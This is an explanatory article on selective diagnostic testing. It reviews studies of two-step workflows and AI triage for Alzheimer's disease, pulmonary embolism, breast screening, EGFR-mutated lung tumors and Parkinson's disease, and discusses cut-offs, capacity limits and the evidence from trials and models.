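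The remaining problem is limited testing capacity. The companion paper by von Kleist and colleagues assumes that testing one patient does not affect others, which rules out staff being overwhelmed by test requests. Estimates from old records can therefore overstate how well a policy will perform when the scanner is busy. If the scanner has 10 slots a day and the policy, including its audits, requests 11 scans a day, the queue grows by one person a day. After 130 days, a new patient waits 13 days.

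If each day's wait costs a patient $100 in health, the price of a scan has by then risen from $400 to $1,700. A scan is worth only $1,675 to a patient at 10 percent risk, so the hospital should no longer order one. A policy that still uses the original price will keep adding to the queue. The hospital should record waiting times and include the current wait in the price, or give the slots to the patients for whom a scan is worth most.

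## What happened when medicine tested selectively

Researchers have tried selective testing on patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease, lung clots, breast cancer and lung tumors, and have modeled it for Parkinson's disease. The patients a policy misses are harder to count than the costly tests it saves, and each of these studies counted them differently.

### Alzheimer's disease: a blood test before the lumbar puncture

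Newer drugs for Alzheimer's disease clear amyloid β, a protein that builds up in the brain, so doctors must confirm that a patient has amyloid before prescribing them. They can do this with a positron emission tomography (PET) scan or a lumbar puncture, which draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. A blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau, is cheaper and easier but less accurate.

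In *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217*, Brum, Cullen and colleagues (2023) studied 348 memory-clinic patients with mild cognitive impairment, 61 percent of whom had amyloid on a PET scan. A model estimated each patient's probability of a positive scan from age, a blood test for p-tau217 and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The workflow uses the model's prediction when that probability is low or high, and only patients in between are sent for a lumbar puncture.

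Brum and colleagues set the lower cut-off so that 90, 95 or 97.5 percent of patients with amyloid scored above it, and the upper cut-off so that the same percentage of patients without amyloid scored below it. The table shows the results, judged against the PET scan. The numbers of wrong calls after lumbar puncture were calculated from the published percentages and are accurate to within a patient or two.

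| Error target | Probabilities sent for lumbar puncture | Patients sent | Wrong calls from blood alone | Wrong calls after lumbar puncture | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 42 to 70 percent | 47 | 36 | 5 | 88.2 percent |
| 95 percent | 31 to 80 percent | 101 | 18 | 14 | 90.5 percent |
| 97.5 percent | 20 to 85 percent | 143 | 8 | 19 | 92.0 percent |

Brum and colleagues report 85.9, 72.7 and 61.2 percent fewer lumbar punctures than if everyone had one, going from the loosest to the strictest cut-offs, although the group sizes imply 86, 71 and 59 percent. The strictest cut-offs require 96 more punctures than the loosest and prevent about 14 wrong calls, or about one for every seven extra punctures. The gain is small because the spinal fluid test also disagrees with the PET scan in about one in seven of the harder cases.

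Solving the earlier threshold formulas in reverse gives the values that would justify each pair of cut-offs. All three pairs fit an action threshold slightly above 50 percent, which means that treating a patient without amyloid is a little worse than failing to treat one who has it. The pairs differ in the burden they assign to a lumbar puncture, which is about 27, 11 and 4 percent of the benefit of treating a patient with amyloid. A clinic can therefore choose among them by asking its patients how much they mind having a lumbar puncture.

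These accuracy figures are probably slightly too high, because Brum and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same 348 patients. They also tried the middle pair of cut-offs on 84 Canadian patients whose blood was tested with a different version of the test. Accuracy was 89.3 percent, with 67.9 percent fewer punctures.

### Why the cut-offs differ between clinics

Stricter targets can enlarge the uncertain group much more than they did in that study. In *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217 in Patients on the Continuum of Alzheimer's Disease*, Dakterzada, López-Ortega and colleagues (2025) checked a blood test against spinal fluid results in 276 patients at a Spanish memory clinic. The share of patients who fell between the cut-offs was 27 percent with 95 percent targets and 61 percent with 97.5 percent targets.

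Most of the increase came from the upper cut-off, which rose from 0.385 to 0.841 picograms per milliliter. Only 99 of the patients had no amyloid, so a 95 percent target allows about five false positives and a 97.5 percent target about two. The readings of about three people therefore more than doubled the cut-off. A clinic with a few hundred patients can't set such strict cut-offs reliably.

Cut-offs also differ between clinics that use the same targets. Silva-Spínola, Durães and colleagues (2026) tested 395 Portuguese patients in *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181*. They used the same make of analyzer as Dakterzada and colleagues, who also list the cut-offs from two other Spanish studies.

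| Patients | Negative below | Positive from |
|---|---|---|
| Dakterzada and colleagues, Spain | 0.156 | 0.385 |
| Two other Spanish studies | 0.185 and 0.186 | 0.354 and 0.388 |
| Silva-Spínola and colleagues, Portugal | 0.14 | 0.43 |

A patient with a reading of 0.17 would be negative under the cut-offs from the two other Spanish studies and uncertain under the rest. A patient with a reading of 0.40 would be positive under any of the Spanish cut-offs but would need a lumbar puncture in Portugal.

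The difference is partly due to chance and partly due to the patients. A clinic that sees people earlier in the disease will find lower readings among those with amyloid, so it needs a lower cut-off to catch 95 percent of them. Dakterzada and colleagues also found higher readings in patients with weaker kidneys, although this effect was much smaller than that of amyloid. The standard for confirming amyloid varies too. *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies have called a PET scan positive at anything from 13.5 to 24 units on the usual scale, and that no cut-off for the blood test is accepted worldwide.

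### People without symptoms

In people without symptoms, researchers have used the blood test the other way round and confirmed its positive results. The reason is the probability of amyloid before the test. Take a blood test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent:

| Probability of amyloid before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 82 percent | 5 percent |
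| 60 percent | 93 percent | 14 percent |
| 80 percent | 97 percent | 31 percent |

When the probability of disease before testing is 33 percent, a negative result is almost certainly correct, but a positive one leaves real doubt. When the probability is 80 percent, which Hazan and colleagues consider plausible for a patient whose doctor already suspects Alzheimer's disease, the negative result is the doubtful one.

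In *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease*, Salvadó, Janelidze and colleagues (2025) combined 12 cohorts totalling 2,916 people without cognitive problems, a third of whom had amyloid. When the blood test's cut-off was set so that 95 percent of people without amyloid tested negative, 79 percent of positive results were correct. Among people who also had a spinal fluid result to check against, confirming positives with a PET scan raised this share from 81 to 99 percent.

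The blood test followed by PET had a high miss rate. It found only 44 percent of the people whose spinal fluid showed amyloid, while PET for everybody found 61 percent. That is tolerable for recruiting volunteers for drug trials, which was the purpose Salvadó and colleagues had in mind, because other volunteers can replace those who are missed. A clinic with an effective drug to offer would need to miss fewer people. It could use a looser cut-off for the blood test, since the second test removes most of the extra false positives. Lowering the blood test's specificity from 95 to 85 percent raised the share found from 44–59 percent to 55–81 percent, depending on which confirmatory test was used.

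The saving depends heavily on the baseline. To find 100 people with amyloid, a trial would need 536 PET scans if it scanned everyone, 329 lumbar punctures if it punctured everyone, or 677 blood tests followed by 124 punctures. Salvadó and colleagues report that blood tests followed by punctures cost 66 to 85 percent less than PET for everyone. Their counts and price ratios imply a saving of only about 11 to 37 percent compared with a puncture for everyone, the cheaper baseline.

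### What the guideline and the regulator allow

The Alzheimer's Association's clinical practice guideline, as Silva-Spínola and colleagues describe it, distinguishes two uses of a blood test. A triage test must have a sensitivity of about 90 percent and a specificity of about 75 percent, and doctors confirm its positive results with a PET scan or spinal fluid test. A confirmatory test must have high sensitivity and specificity, and doctors can use it without this confirmation.

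The triage standard protects patients less than it may seem to. In a memory clinic where 60 percent of patients have amyloid, a patient with a negative result on a test that only just meets the standard would still have a 17 percent chance of having amyloid. Where 33 percent of patients have amyloid, the chance would be 6 percent. A clinic should therefore work out what a negative result means for its own patients before treating one as final.

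The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test for amyloid in May 2025, for people aged 55 or over with signs of cognitive decline. The test measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid β, and results between its two cut-offs are indeterminate. According to the agency's announcement, fewer than 20 percent of 499 patients had indeterminate results. PET scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 91.7 percent of the positive results and 97.3 percent of the negative ones.

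### Lung clots: moving the cut-off with the probability

Doctors who suspect a blood clot in the lung adjust the cheaper test's cut-off to the patient. That test measures D-dimer, a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down clots, and the costlier one is usually a CT scan with injected dye. The traditional rule is to scan anyone with a reading of 500 nanograms per milliliter or more. But a slightly raised reading is weak evidence of a clot, so a patient who was very unlikely to have one before the test is still unlikely to have one after it.

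In *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability*, Kearon, de Wit and colleagues (2019) had Canadian doctors score each patient's probability of pulmonary embolism from symptoms and history. Patients with a low probability were scanned only if their D-dimer reached 1,000. The limit stayed at 500 for a moderate probability, and everyone with a high probability had a scan. Of 2,017 patients, 34.3 percent had chest imaging, compared with the 51.9 percent who would have had it under the traditional limit.

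None of the 1,325 patients whom the blood test cleared had a clot in the next three months. The 315 with a low probability and a reading between 500 and 999 matter most for judging the new rule, because only they went without a scan because of it. With so few people in that group, the true rate of clots could still be as high as 1.2 percent.

In a Dutch study of 3,465 patients, van der Hulle, Cheung and colleagues (2017) replaced a score with three yes-or-no questions. With the questions, 48 percent of patients avoided a scan, compared with 34 percent under the traditional rule. Of the 2,946 patients in whom doctors ruled out a clot, 18 had one within three months, and a clot was the known or possible cause of death in 6 of them.

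In both studies every patient followed the new rule, so there were no observed outcomes under the traditional one to compare. Freund, Chauvin and colleagues (2021) compared two rules directly by having 18 emergency departments in France and Spain switch between them in random order. The control rule already raised the D-dimer limit with age. Chest imaging fell from 40.0 percent of patients under the control rule to 30.4 percent under the new one. Later clots occurred in five patients (0.80 percent) under the control rule and one (0.15 percent) under the new one. These numbers are too small to show that the new rule is safer, but they make it unlikely that it is much worse.

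Following patients for three months is a practical way to handle missing results, because it reveals the clots that later cause harm. Small clots that dissolve unnoticed don't count as misses, which is reasonable if treating them would have done no good.

### Breast screening: which images need a second radiologist

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could decide whose images need a second reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-assisted reading, in which the system scored each set of images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on images scored 8 or higher.

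*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.2 percent of women in the AI group had a score of 10. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2 percent fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. There were 772 false alarms in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

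Some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed anyone, so a better measure is interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's preset criterion for accepting the AI system, which allowed at most 20 percent more interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both.

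This trial is the strongest evidence in medicine that a selective policy can match testing everyone, but it doesn't show that selection caused the improvement. The AI system both chose images for a second reading and marked suspicious spots, and the trial tested the two together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an analysis in which a second radiologist finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group of this size. The AI group found 76 more than the control group, so the marks and scores probably helped the first reader a good deal. The trial could have separated the effects by adding two groups with AI marks, one with two readers for everyone and one with a single reader for everyone. If the single-reader group did as well as the two-reader group, no one would need a second reading.

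Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women does show that the score picks out the right images. In the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The women with a score of 10 had 85 percent of these cancers, while a random group of the same size would have had about 7 percent. The table understates the cancers among low scorers because they had only one reader, who will have missed some.

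It is still unclear whether the system saves money, because the trial counted readings but not hours or the price of the software, which has to score every woman's images. Sánchez (2026) also notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

### Lung tumors: sparing the tissue

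In lung cancer testing, tissue can be the scarce resource. Some lung tumors have a mutation in the EGFR gene that makes them respond to particular drugs. A rapid test for the mutation uses up part of a small biopsy, and up to a quarter of the samples are then unsuitable for full genetic sequencing, which gives more information. Some patients need another biopsy.

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes EAGLE, a model that predicts the mutation from the stained slide that pathologists already prepare, so it uses no extra tissue. When EAGLE's prediction is clear enough, the laboratory can skip the rapid test and save the tissue for sequencing, which positive cases still need.

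The developers ran a silent trial in which their model, EAGLE, scored new cases as they arrived. According to Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the lead researcher works, clinicians could not see the predictions and care did not change. EAGLE had an AUROC of 0.890. Compared with giving everyone a rapid test, the workflow could have cut rapid tests by up to 43 percent while matching their performance. The size of the reduction depends on how clear a prediction must be before the laboratory relies on it.

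A silent trial shows that the signal works on current patients, with the faded slides and unusual cases that a curated dataset may lack. It can't show whether patients get the right drug sooner or need fewer repeat biopsies, because nobody acted on the predictions. The signal may also be weaker at other hospitals. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction in Lung Cancer* found an AUROC of 0.83 among 1,759 patients at another American cancer center, and reported that performance varied with ancestry. A hospital would have to check its own cut-offs in each group of patients before skipping any rapid tests.

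### Parkinson's disease: a saving on paper

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Economic value of AI-based MRI triage for Parkinson's disease*, modeled a policy but did not test it on patients. Doctors who are unsure whether someone has Parkinson's disease may order a PET scan. In the model, software first analyzes a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, and only patients it flags get PET. They compared this with giving PET to every patient with an uncertain diagnosis who can afford it, which they assumed to be 70 percent of those patients.

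In a model of 97,776 South Korean patients, half of whom have the disease, the software correctly spares 31,381 people (32.1 percent) a PET scan. It misses 1,951 people with the disease. They make up 2.0 percent of all patients, the figure given in the paper, and 5.7 percent of the people with the disease who would otherwise have had a scan. Another 15,047 people who could not previously afford PET now get a scan, on the assumption that a positive MRI result would make it reimbursable. Overall, the number of scans falls by about 27 percent.

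Kim and colleagues estimate a net benefit of $31 million a year in South Korea if every hospital uses the software, and $253 million in the United States. One co-author works for the company that makes the software. The inputs deserve more attention than the totals:

- The model gives the software a sensitivity of 94.3 percent and a specificity of 91.7 percent, against 93.2 and 85.7 percent for PET. If the cheaper test is the better one on both counts, the obvious rival policy is to stop using PET for these patients, and the model does not include it.
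- A missed diagnosis counts only as higher medical costs, which in South Korea are $691 a year. Skipping the scan saves $735. Each missed patient therefore makes the Korean program look slightly cheaper.

The model also gives no value to the health of patients who gain an early diagnosis. When 30 percent of patients cannot afford PET, more people gain a scan than lose one, so counting health would probably strengthen the case for the software. If everyone could afford PET, the software would miss about 2,800 people and give no one new access. The Korean saving would then disappear if each delayed diagnosis did more than about $13,000 of harm.

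### Trials, old records and models

A trial shows how people act on a test result, which running the software on old images cannot. Radiologists in MASAI had instructions to recall women in the top 1 percent of scores except for obvious false alarms, and they recalled only 39 percent of these women. But a trial tests one policy at a time, and MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare a single cut-off with double reading.

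The software can also change before a trial's results are available. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but to about 45 percent of interval cancers, the same as before. The upgrade would probably make it safer to skip second readings but do little to find the cancers that radiologists already miss. Old records are well suited to comparing versions, and Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images so that researchers can score them again with later ones.

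When every patient in a dataset has both results, researchers can also try many cut-offs on the same people, as Brum and colleagues did. They had to assume that every uncertain patient would have the lumbar puncture. Hazan and colleagues point out that some bleeding disorders rule out the procedure and that patients on blood thinners must first stop taking them. If a fifth of the 143 patients in Brum and colleagues' widest uncertain band declined the puncture, about 29 people would be left without an answer, and the workflow's accuracy would not apply to them.

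*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with a study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and another that gave AI to radiologists who read alone. On average, AI raised cancer detection by 13 percent, but the review advises against using this figure because the three studies tested different uses of AI. Only MASAI used the AI score to decide which images got a second reading.

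A model can estimate outcomes that neither trials nor records measure, such as what happens to people who never get a scan because they can't pay for one. It is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the Korean model, the software could cost up to $226 per scan, instead of the assumed $7, before the benefit vanished, so its price is not worth much further study. The harm of a delayed diagnosis and the share of patients who go without PET are worth studying further.
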